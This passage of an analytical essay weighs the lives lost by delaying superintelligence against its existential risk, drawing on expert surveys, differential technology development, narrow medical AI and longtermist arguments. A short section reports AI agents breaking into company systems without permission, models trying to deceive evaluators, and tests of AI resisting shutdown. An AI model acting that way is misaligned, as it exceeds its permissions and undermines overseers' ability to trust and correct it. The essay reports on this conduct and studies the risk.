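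But a better drug does not always make a trial shorter. Covid was spreading so fast that vaccine trials soon had enough infections to compare. A drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's in 50-year-olds might need 20 years of follow-up, however well it works, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the disease. Amodei recognises this problem for ageing, and thinks reliable biological markers might be what researchers in that field need most. But researchers may have to follow people for years to establish that a marker is reliable.

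Getting treatments and vaccines to people is even slower. The United States licensed a hepatitis B vaccine in 1981, but most poor countries did not add one to their routine vaccination programmes until after 2000. Antibiotics cure most cases of tuberculosis, but it still kills about 1.2 million people a year, and better drug design would not save patients who never see a doctor.

Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He points out that some inventions, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine, make delivery easier, and that AI could plan vaccination campaigns better than people do. He is less confident about delivery than about the science, because corruption, weak institutions and distrust of new treatments are harder for an AI to fix. Judging by the hepatitis B vaccine, his guess seems optimistic.

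### What a year's delay costs

A simple estimate of the lives lost to one year's delay is:

yearly deaths × share the technology could prevent × probability that it delivers

The low column below assumes that AI brings useful new drugs that mostly reach richer countries, and that even this is unlikely. The high column assumes that AI would probably end most disease and ageing everywhere. The table uses UN projections of 63.6 million deaths in 2026 and 685 million from 2026 to 2035.

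| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deaths preventable | 10% | 90% |
| Probability that the technology delivers | 20% | 80% |
| Expected cost of one year's delay | 1.3 million lives | 46 million lives |
| Expected cost of ten years' delay | 14 million lives | 490 million lives |

The high estimate is 36 times the low one, and informed people could defend either. Even the low estimate is about twice the yearly death toll from malaria, easily large enough that delay must be justified under the benefit heuristic. Whether a justification is good enough may depend on where the true number falls in this range.

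Even if the cures take decades to reach people, a slow rollout affects who dies because of a delay, and when, but not how many. Suppose the technology prevents no deaths in its first year, a third of preventable deaths in the second, two-thirds in the third and all of them from then on. Starting a year later loses a third of a year's full benefit in each of three years, which adds up to one full year's benefit.

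The total is smaller if AI is not the bottleneck. If clinics can introduce only a few new treatments a year and already have a long queue, a one-year delay in inventing another may cause no deaths. The estimate assumes that delaying AI by a year delays every later step by a year, so it is usually too high.

Setting medical progress back by ten years could lead to hundreds of millions of early deaths, but the figure some opponents of a pause give, around a billion people alive today, is an extreme upper limit. The UN expects only 685 million deaths from all causes in the ten years from 2026, so a delay in that decade could not lead to a billion. With about 92 million deaths a year around 2050, a ten-year delay then could lead to over 900 million early deaths if the technology were certain to arrive and could prevent every death. On the high assumptions in the table, the figure would be about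 660 million. Both of these later figures include some people who have not been born yet, so the number of people alive today who would die early is lower.

### What would happen anyway

Because only the incremental benefit counts, estimates like those above need two subtractions.

The first deduction is for the lives ordinary research would save anyway. Amodei says that death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate they would fall by 18% in ten years, by 78% by 2100, and by 95% in about 150 years. Cancer killed about 9.7 million people worldwide in 2022. If the trend held everywhere and nothing else changed, after ten years ordinary progress would be preventing 1.8 million of those deaths a year. An AI that had cut cancer deaths by 95% by then would be preventing 9.2 million a year, 7.4 million more than ordinary progress.

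The second subtraction is for safer forms of AI. Suppose that, in the high column of the table, ordinary medicine and safer AI together would prevent 40% of deaths by the date when superintelligence could prevent 90%. Superintelligence would then add only 50 percentage points, and the number of lives lost by delaying it a year would fall from 46 million to 25 million. Nobody knows the true percentage, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that it is zero.

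The subtraction is larger for some causes of death than for others. Tuberculosis patients mostly need existing drugs, and many cancers may yield to better versions of tools that scientists already have. Ageing is the best candidate for a problem that only superintelligence could solve soon. So the incremental benefit of the most dangerous AI probably consists mainly of the least certain cure. It could still be enormous, because stopping ageing would add far more years to each life than curing any single disease. (Progress against ageing by other means would also affect how long it is worth waiting.)

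Amodei's forecast does not separate the benefits of safer AI from those of the dangerous kind. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says that the level of AI that raises civilisational concerns for him is the powerful AI he described in 2024. He has since called for slower development. An option between narrow tools and powerful AI is to stop at roughly today's general models and spend years applying them to medicine. The enzyme and vault results came from models of this kind, and nobody yet knows how much more such models could do.

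### Building the safer things first

*Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors, including the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe, argues that governments should influence the order in which technologies arrive by delaying those that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Bostrom had proposed a similar idea in 2002. Some risk-reducing technologies make a dangerous technology safer to use, as a containment system does for a reactor. Others defend against it, as vaccines do against engineered viruses, or replace it, as solar power replaces coal.

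The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the overall speed of progress. Suppose a way to make dangerous viruses will be available in five years and a good defence in eight. The world would be exposed for three years, and a 2% risk of catastrophe each year would add up to about 6%. Bringing the defence forward by two years and delaying the dangerous method by one would remove the gap. Delaying both by three years would leave the risk at about 6% and postpone any benefits.

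In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related approach called d/acc, where "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy and "acc" stands for acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as air filters, rapid vaccine development and secure software. Unlike many people who worry about AI, he is nearly as worried about giving one government or company enough power to control it as he is about AI itself. But in 2025 he suggested giving governments the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if AI became too dangerous, so he does not think defence alone is sure to be enough.

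Both approaches depend on knowing in advance which technologies are protective, and this is often unclear. Research on how viruses spread, for example, helps people design vaccines and might also help them design viruses. A government that wanted to slow only the dangerous technologies would also need other governments to do the same.

### Keeping the medical AI

Some people who want to stop general AI would allow medical AI to continue. In *Time* magazine in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He said he might exempt systems that work only on biology, provided nobody trained them on internet text or to the point where they began to talk or plan. He would have dropped the exemption at once if it complicated the agreement.

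Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, makes a fuller proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger lies in combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He would prohibit a system that could do nearly any intellectual job without supervision but allow AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, because it is superhuman at only one task and does nothing on its own.

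A limit on the computing power used for training could enforce part of this. Evo 2, one of the largest AI models of DNA, took about 2 × 10^24 calculations to train, while the largest general models have taken more than 10^26. A limit between the two would allow Evo 2 but not the largest general models. It would be crude, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for any given ability.

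Narrow does not mean harmless, however. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, at a small American drug company, reported what happened when they changed a drug-design program to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that the program predicted would be even more poisonous. They made none of them. The US government took a similar worry seriously in 2023, when it required companies to report general models trained with more than 10^26 calculations but set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences a thousand times lower. (It revoked the order in 2025.)

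This objection shows that narrow medical AI needs safeguards, but not that it is as dangerous as superintelligence. Someone had to direct the drug-design program towards VX, and that person would still have needed chemicals, equipment and skill to make it. Companies that sell DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people and other complex organisms out of its training data. These measures would be of little use against a system that was cleverer than their designers and working to get round them. But an engineered pandemic could still kill a large part of humanity, so narrow AI also carries some risk.

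The other objection is that narrow AI may not be good enough. Amodei imagines AI in biology as a virtual biologist that chooses experiments, runs them and invents new methods, rather than as a tool for analysing data. Such a system would need general abilities. The enzyme search gives his view some support. Yoon and colleagues point out that Claude noticed a pattern nobody had told it to look for, whereas conventional programs search for features specified in advance. General models can also do work that once required specialised ones. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two versions of Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets with little human help. Over 20% of the designs succeeded, with rates for individual targets ranging from zero to 90%.

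AlphaFold, AI's most celebrated success in biology, is a narrow system. It worked because scientists had spent decades collecting the structures of proteins. Nobody has a comparable collection for ageing, and a general model would lack the data too until somebody did the experiments. Yuval Elani, who works on biochemical technologies at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots are not close to doing the fiddly one-off experiments that a good student does almost by instinct. If laboratory work limits progress, then spending money on better measurements and automated laboratories could bring many of the cures sooner without making AI more intelligent. But if Amodei is right that talent is the limit, giving up general AI would mean forgoing much more of the benefit.

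### Adopting it one sector at a time

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman suggest another way to keep some of the benefits, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes every sector more productive but might be able to cause a disaster. If a disaster happens, only some sectors can go back to the old technology. Each year without a disaster gives people reason to think the technology is safer.

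Suppose there is a 50% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 26%. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should usually start slowly and speed up as confidence grows. If the damage from a disaster rises with the technology's productivity, faster improvement may even justify slower adoption, because more harm would be possible by the time anyone discovered the danger.

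Companies left to themselves would adopt advanced AI too quickly, since they would pay for only part of the damage it caused. Applying the same rule to every sector would help but would generally not be enough, because AI could do far more harm in some sectors than in others. Governments could instead keep it out of the riskiest sectors until they know more. Drug design, unlike running a power grid or an army, looks like a good place to start, since trials already catch most bad drugs before they reach many people.

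The model fits today's AI better than it fits superintelligence. If the danger comes all at once, when a system first becomes able to overpower humanity, ten years without a disaster from weaker systems would be little reassurance. The model also works only if sectors can be separated. A hospital can stop using a faulty scanner without affecting the army, but a superintelligence licensed only to design drugs would still be able to attack a power grid.

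## How likely is the catastrophe, and how well is that known?

The calculations so far have used made-up launch risks such as 5%. People who study AI estimate its existential risk at anywhere from about 0.1% to well above 50%. Some of this spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from asking different people different questions.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace has led four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One question is how likely progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In December 2024 the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that the middle half of the answers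 ranged from 1% to 25%, which leaves outsiders with no consensus to trust.

A year earlier, the median answer to the same question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median doubled while the mean barely moved, probably because most people answer in round numbers. If a modest share of researchers raise their answer from 5% to 10%, the median can double.

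Only 10% of the 19,874 people invited to the 2024 survey replied, and researchers who think the risk is negligible may be less likely to open a survey about it. A reader made this objection to the 2023 survey in a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). In the extreme case, if all the non-respondents would have said 1%, the mean for everyone invited would be under 3%. The survey may also underrepresent the most worried researchers, some of whom work at the leading AI companies. The organisers invited authors from six academic conferences and journals, and those companies now publish less in them.

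The survey's answers about dates are a reason to treat the 10% as a rough estimate. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. It gave the same chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098, 56 years later. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. If a change of wording can move a date that far, it can probably change a probability a lot too.

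Averages were about as high more than a decade ago. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that experts put the chance of human-level machine intelligence turning out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. The experts' average probability for an existential catastrophe was 18%, according to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022). The 2024 mean was almost the same, although the two surveys asked different people different questions.

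### Forecasting panels and individual estimates

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

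In an earlier study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Weeks of discussion barely changed either group's estimate. Their answers were closer when they considered a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. The groups disagreed more about how soon and how completely AI could go wrong than about whether it could go badly wrong at all.

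Individual estimates vary at least as much. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The same article reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without giving a date. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, thinks the risk is above 10% within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026)

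*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two loosely worded estimates. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, gave a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei gave a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover and worries more about a few organisations controlling AI, as TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports.

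### Why the numbers differ so much

| Who answered | When | What counted as a catastrophe | By when | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| AI experts on a forecasting panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
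| Worried experts | 2023 | Extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, mostly superforecasters | 2023 | Extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years | 2100 | 0.12% |
| People prominent in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |

The estimated probability of a catastrophe can change severalfold depending on how catastrophe is defined. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but only a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.4%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a far lower threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large.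 Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

Launch risk is the risk that everyone dies, so the researchers' 10% overstates it if some of them were thinking of permanent disempowerment. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did not distinguish the two outcomes when he told TVW that the median researcher sees about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The difference is large on the person-affecting view, because people who lost control of their future but lived for centuries in good health would lose much less than people who died. Someone who cares mainly about future generations might think the two outcomes almost equally bad.

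Risk estimates also depend on the time span they cover. Hubinger's 10% covers one decade. If a 10% risk per decade continued until 2100, the total risk would be about 54%. But a launch happens once, so if he expects it within the decade, his estimate for the whole century might be only a little above 10%.

Anyone deciding whether to launch a superintelligence needs to know the risk of catastrophe if one is launched. Suppose a forecaster puts the overall risk at 10%, attributes all of it to superintelligence, and sees only a 50% chance that anyone will launch one. Those estimates imply a 20% risk if one is launched. Overall estimates also depend on the precautions the forecaster expects. In a comment on Hanania's article, a reader suggests that some optimists assume governments will ban or restrict the technology. If so, their low estimates are a poor argument against restricting it.

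People who fear AI are more likely to work on AI safety or go to talks about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median estimate of about 50% beforehand, ten times the median in the 2023 survey of researchers. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have raised the estimates. People who build AI for a living may have the opposite bias. Asking language models doesn't help either. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the researchers' question to 241 of them, but warns that their answers probably reflect published polls.

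The risk is hard to estimate mainly because there are no past launches of such a technology to count. When the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance of a pandemic that kills over a million people in a year, it could start from the fact that death rates had risen above the equivalent level four times in 100 years. That suggests a chance of 4% a year, or 33.5% over ten years, which the forecasters could then adjust for better medicine and more travel. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Some of the 50 Nordic researchers and experts polled by Svenska Dagbladet also said too little is known for an estimate,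 while three mathematics professors said 60–80% by 2050, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Nobody can safely test whether superintelligence would kill everyone, but researchers can test parts of the claim, such as whether AI systems resist correction, and examine particular routes to extinction. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could easily make a virus to wipe out humanity, because assembly fails if one piece is out of place. That makes one route less likely, though a superintelligence might find others.

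An uncertain risk can still be large. Someone who thinks the worried experts and the sceptics are equally likely to be right should use the average of 20% and 0.12%, which is about 10%. Even someone who is 90% sure the sceptics are right should use 2.1%. In the earlier example of a ten-year wait, launching now is better at a 2.1% risk if one counts lives, but waiting is better if one counts life-years and the technology adds only ten years to each life.

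### What the evidence of 2026 adds

In 2026, AI agents under test broke into real companies' systems without permission, and developers reported models that tried to deceive their evaluators in simulations. These failures show that developers cannot yet reliably make their systems follow instructions. The failures do not measure the probability of extinction, which also depends on whether a future system could overpower humanity and whether people would stop it in time.

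How much the incidents should change an estimate depends on how much more likely they were if superintelligence will be deadly than if it will be safe. If they were twice as likely, an estimate of 10% should rise to 18%, but one of 0.12% only to 0.24%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier study, worried experts and sceptics looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The two groups expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

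The incidents could even lower the risk by frightening people into acting. Some forecasters on the institute's 2026 panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

Faster progress in AI capabilities may matter more than the incidents. Suppose someone accepts the panel's risk figures of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, and considers only these two cases. If the events of 2026 raise their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 50%, their risk estimate for 2100 should rise from 3.6% to 6%, even if they learned nothing new about alignment.

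Several well-informed people spoke out in September 2026, after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in protest. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI on human feedback, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Christiano gave no number. Hinton's 10% within a decade matches the figure Hubinger had just made public, so Hinton may have been endorsing that figure rather than making his own estimate.

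Wider opinion may have changed less. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* cites a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers that October, in which just over four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. In the December 2024 survey, 51% gave at least 10%. But the Cybernews poll was small and asked a different question, so it could easily have missed a rise in concern.

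### How much of the risk would time remove?

Whether to delay depends on three quantities. The total risk is the chance that launching now causes an existential catastrophe. The removable risk is the part of the total risk that more time for safety work would eliminate. The offset risk is the chance of some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, that a safe superintelligence would have prevented.

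Survey questions are almost always about total risk, but whether to wait also depends on how much further work would lower that risk. If the launch risk is 30% and no amount of work would lower it, waiting ten years makes the launch no safer, though people may decide never to launch at all. If the risk is only 5% but five years of work would bring it down to 1%, waiting prevents 332 million expected deaths from the launch, a large benefit to weigh against the deaths during the wait.

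The removable and offset risks pull in opposite directions. Suppose a safe launch would end every other existential risk. Launching now carries a risk r. Waiting a year carries a chance s of some other catastrophe in that year and then, if humanity survives, a launch with a lower risk r′. Waiting reduces existential risk overall when

r − r′ > s × (1 − r′)

The left side is the removable risk. The right side is the offset risk multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well, because a failed launch would not save anyone from the other dangers.

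McAleese puts r at 50% for a superintelligence launched in 2022. He chose a number between his own guess of 90% or more for a world that had done no safety work and Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for this century, which assumes serious efforts to reduce the risk. He guesses that each year of safety work would remove about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take 50 years. He says both guesses are very uncertain, but thinks they are good enough to compare with other risks that are hundreds of times smaller.

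Some of those other risks, such as nuclear war and asteroid strikes, build up for as long as humanity is exposed to them. McAleese follows Bostrom in calling these state risks and, using Ord's figures, puts them at about 0.003% a year, which is far too small to justify hurrying.

Step risks from other new technologies, such as engineered viruses, are larger. Ord's figures for these add up to about 8% this century, not much less than his 10% for AI. McAleese concludes that if the true total is higher than the AI risk, or rising, developing superintelligence sooner might make humanity safer. But for a one-year delay, the yearly risk matters more than the total. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, 8% is about 0.1% a year. On McAleese's numbers, waiting a year would then remove one percentage point of risk and add about 0.05, so the reduction would be roughly 20 times the increase.

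The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel suggests that the offset risk is no higher than this. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance that some event before 2100 will kill a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 10% chance that AI will cause such an event. That leaves very roughly 5% for all other causes, or 0.07% a year, and most such disasters would not be existential. However, the yearly risk may not be constant. It could rise sharply once making a deadly virus becomes easy, and AI well short of superintelligence might make it easy sooner.

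Waiting adds more risk than it removes if safety work is slow enough. For example, if launching carried a 5% risk and a year's safety work removed only 0.05 percentage points of it, a year's delay would add nearly twice as much risk as it removed. So whether to wait can depend on the speed of safety progress, even when everyone agrees on the total risk.

Hardly anyone has tried to estimate that speed. The study of 272 experts comes closest. When the experts assumed cost-effective precautions, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. That drop is the estimated effect of precautions, and a delay without them would achieve much less. Researchers in the 2023 survey disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity, although most wanted safety research to be given higher priority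 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

Safety work may slow down because researchers tend to solve the easier problems first. It may also speed up, because more researchers are joining the field and their work becomes more useful as the systems they study come to resemble the one that somebody will launch. McAleese guesses that these effects roughly cancel out, so he assumes steady progress. He also warns that waiting could make the launch more dangerous, because computing power may become so cheap during a long delay that many more groups could build a superintelligence, including some without safety teams. Models for calculating the best launch date need a rate of safety progress as an input. A forecasting panel could at least ask experts to estimate the launch risk in 2030 and in 2035 for a stated amount of safety work.

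## How does counting these benefits conflict with short-term and long-term priorities?

People who agree on every probability can still disagree about how fast to develop AI, because they differ over how far ahead to look. Short-termism prioritizes the needs and harms of the present and the next few years. Longtermism treats effects on the far future as a central, or the main, consideration. Either view can support fast or slow development, although short-termism might seem to favor getting AI quickly for its cures and longtermism to favor going slowly because of its dangers.

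### Priority to the present

Short-termism seems to favour developing AI quickly, because the people AI might save are alive now and many will be dead in ten years. But short-termists also tend to prefer help that has already worked, worry about harm AI is doing today, and want benefits within a few years. All of this counts against relying on superintelligence.

Proven programmes can save lives cheaply. The charity evaluator GiveWell looks for those that save or improve the most lives per dollar. Its *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost of saving a life, for grants made in 2022–2024, at $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with preventive malaria medicine and $5,500 with mosquito nets. Payments that encourage parents in northern Nigeria to vaccinate their babies save a life for about $4,500. Coefficient Giving (2026) raised its commitment for the year from $175 million to $1 billion,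 an increase it describes as a one-off in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*.

At $4,500 a life, a billion dollars spent on the health programmes saves about 220,000 people. The earlier estimates of expected lives lost to a year's delay in AI ranged from 1.3 million to 46 million. To save as many people as the health programmes, a billion dollars spent on faster AI would have to bring the cures forward by two months on the low estimate, or by less than two days on the high one. The money might not speed up AI even that much, since companies already have strong commercial reasons to hurry. However, this comparison is only about where to spend money. Letting a company launch its AI doesn't reduce funding for mosquito nets, so someone who gives only to malaria charities can still object to a delay.

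Other short-termists worry more about the harm AI does now. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to security footage of a theft. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI, the researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that fantasies of an AI utopia or apocalypse distract from present harms, such as the exploitation of workers. Anyone who shares their view will give little weight to the billions of lives AI might save or end.

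One way to favour early benefits is to apply a discount rate. Suppose a cure has an even chance of saving a million people in 2046, 20 years from now. Its 500,000 expected lives saved count as 277,000 today at a discount rate of 3%, and as 74,000 at 10%. At either rate, a health programme that saves 300,000 people this year would be the better choice.

Discounting lives is controversial. Uncertainty is a good reason to give a distant cure less weight, but the even chance of success already accounts for it. Many philosophers think the date of a death makes no difference to how bad it is. Discounting also applies to catastrophes. At 3% a year, eight billion deaths in 2046 count as 4.4 billion now. Discounting has little effect on events a few years away. Someone who expects superintelligence in three years would reduce its benefits and harms by only about 8%, so for them superintelligence is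 already a short-term issue.

### Astronomical waste

The best-known longtermist argument for safety starts as an argument for speed. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many possible lives are lost because humanity has not yet settled other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, a region of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. He thinks the resources around one star could power computers doing 10^42 operations a second, using technology that engineers have at least outlined. A human brain does perhaps 10^17, so each star could support 10^25 simulated people at once, and the supercluster 10^38. If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 possible lives, or about 10^29 a second.

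Bostrom also gives an estimate for readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, assuming ten billion biological humans around each star. Bringing settlement forward by one second would still add more than ten trillion lives, around a hundred times the number of people who have lived so far.

The estimate assumes that these lives would be worth living. It also assumes that a person's happiness counts no less when many others are happy or when it comes later. Bostrom thinks similar conclusions follow for anyone who even partly holds these views.

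Humanity might never settle the stars, which would be a far greater loss than settling them late. Reducing that risk can therefore matter more than speeding up technological progress, even though the argument so far seems to make progress most urgent. If the future could last a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose 1% of it, the same amount that would be gained by raising the chance of having that future by one percentage point. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it removed one-millionth of a percentage point of risk.

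Bostrom advises utilitarians to minimise existential risk, which would favour an earlier launch if waiting added more risk than it removed. Writers now often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction, as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out, but Bostrom originally meant the loss from delay.

Bostrom gives different advice to utilitarians who hold a person-affecting view. If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from settling other star systems, extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each existing person, or 240 billion years in total for the six billion people alive in 2003. He considers this a disaster on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not take priority over everything else.

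Some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from far-future technology if AI or medicine found a way to stop ageing. Bostrom argues that technological forecasts are too unreliable to put the chance of this below 1%. The benefit to those people could be enormous, though he admits that extra wealth does little for someone already rich. Bill Gates, for example, does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But future technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers, which might not lose their value so quickly.

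On these assumptions, people alive now have to survive, as well as humanity as a whole. A person-affecting utilitarian then has to balance the risk that people alive now die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe, as Bostrom does in his 2026 paper. But his minimum probability of 1% is questionable. The poor record of forecasts is also a reason to doubt people who predict an end to ageing. And if every promised breakthrough had at least a 1% chance, anyone could dominate the calculation by promising large enough benefits.

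### Do possible people count?

The philosopher Jan Narveson held that we should favour making existing people happy but be neutral about creating new happy people. If he is right, the trillions of potential lives lost every second don't count as a loss, however many there are. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, suggests that neutrality might succeed as an objection to longtermism even if the number of future lives is astronomical, while many other objections would need smaller numbers to succeed.

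Miserable lives are a problem for neutrality, the view that creating a person is in itself neither good nor bad. Most people think a couple have a strong reason not to conceive a child who would live in constant agony. If a possible child's suffering counts against having it, a possible child's happiness should presumably count for something too.

Neutrality also has a consistency problem. Suppose the couple could have a child with a good life, or the same child with an even better one. If each option is exactly as good as having no child, then the two are equally good, which is plainly false. Defenders of neutrality can reply that having a happy child is neither better nor worse than having no child, nor exactly as good, because no precise comparison is possible. This avoids the contradiction, but it makes many choices that affect population impossible to rank.

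Rejecting possible people as a reason for action removes both the loss Bostrom attributes to delay and his case for putting safety first. It therefore does not make speed the better choice, and it leaves only the interests of people who exist to consider.

### How long would the future last?

Bostrom's exchange rate between risk and delay depends on a very long future. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad argues that many longtermists are not justified in expecting one. He notes that they often combine claims of a vast future with high estimates of existential risk, such as Toby Ord's one in six for this century. If the risk stays that high in every century, humanity will probably not last long.

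Thorstad's simplest model gives every century the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

If existential risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like ours, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

Reducing the risk this century is worth surprisingly little. If the risk is 20% per century, halving it this century adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival. Surviving the century is worth five centuries, including the present one, so the gain is worth half a century. If the risk is 2% per century, halving it adds only one percentage point, but surviving is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again half a century. The gains are equal because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but also shortens the future that survival would save. At 20% per century, removing one percentage point is worth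 five years of human life at its present scale, far less than ten million.

Assuming that later centuries are more valuable raises these numbers, but pessimism about risk still lowers them. Suppose the value of a century grows with the square of time, so that the tenth is worth a hundred times as much as the first. If the risk per century is 0.02%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about five million centuries like ours. If the risk is 20%, the same cut is worth only 4.5 centuries like ours.

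Longtermists can reply that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" between gaining the power to destroy themselves and learning to control it. Thorstad accepts that a time of perils could restore the case for safety, but only if it is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying each day for a weekend has good reason to concentrate on surviving it. If the danger lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

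By his calculations, if the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If the 20% risk lasts 20 centuries instead, the same cut is worth only three.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the danger to pass. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence or a virus that travellers could carry. Closer cooperation between countries would help, but several countries already contain at least 5% of humanity. Uniting the world would therefore give their leaders at most 20 times as many people to protect, and the risk has to fall by much more than a factor of 20. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption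 as the source of danger, whereas the worst risks come from technology. Some safety research is also dangerous, because a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth could push one towards it.

He sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger because he says it raises too many questions for one paper. This leaves a large gap in the argument about superintelligence. A safe superintelligence might prevent all later catastrophes, though several competing ones might create new dangers. Believers in a safe future still have to assume a great deal, because one percentage point of risk is worth ten million years only if the risk after a successful launch is about one in ten million per century.

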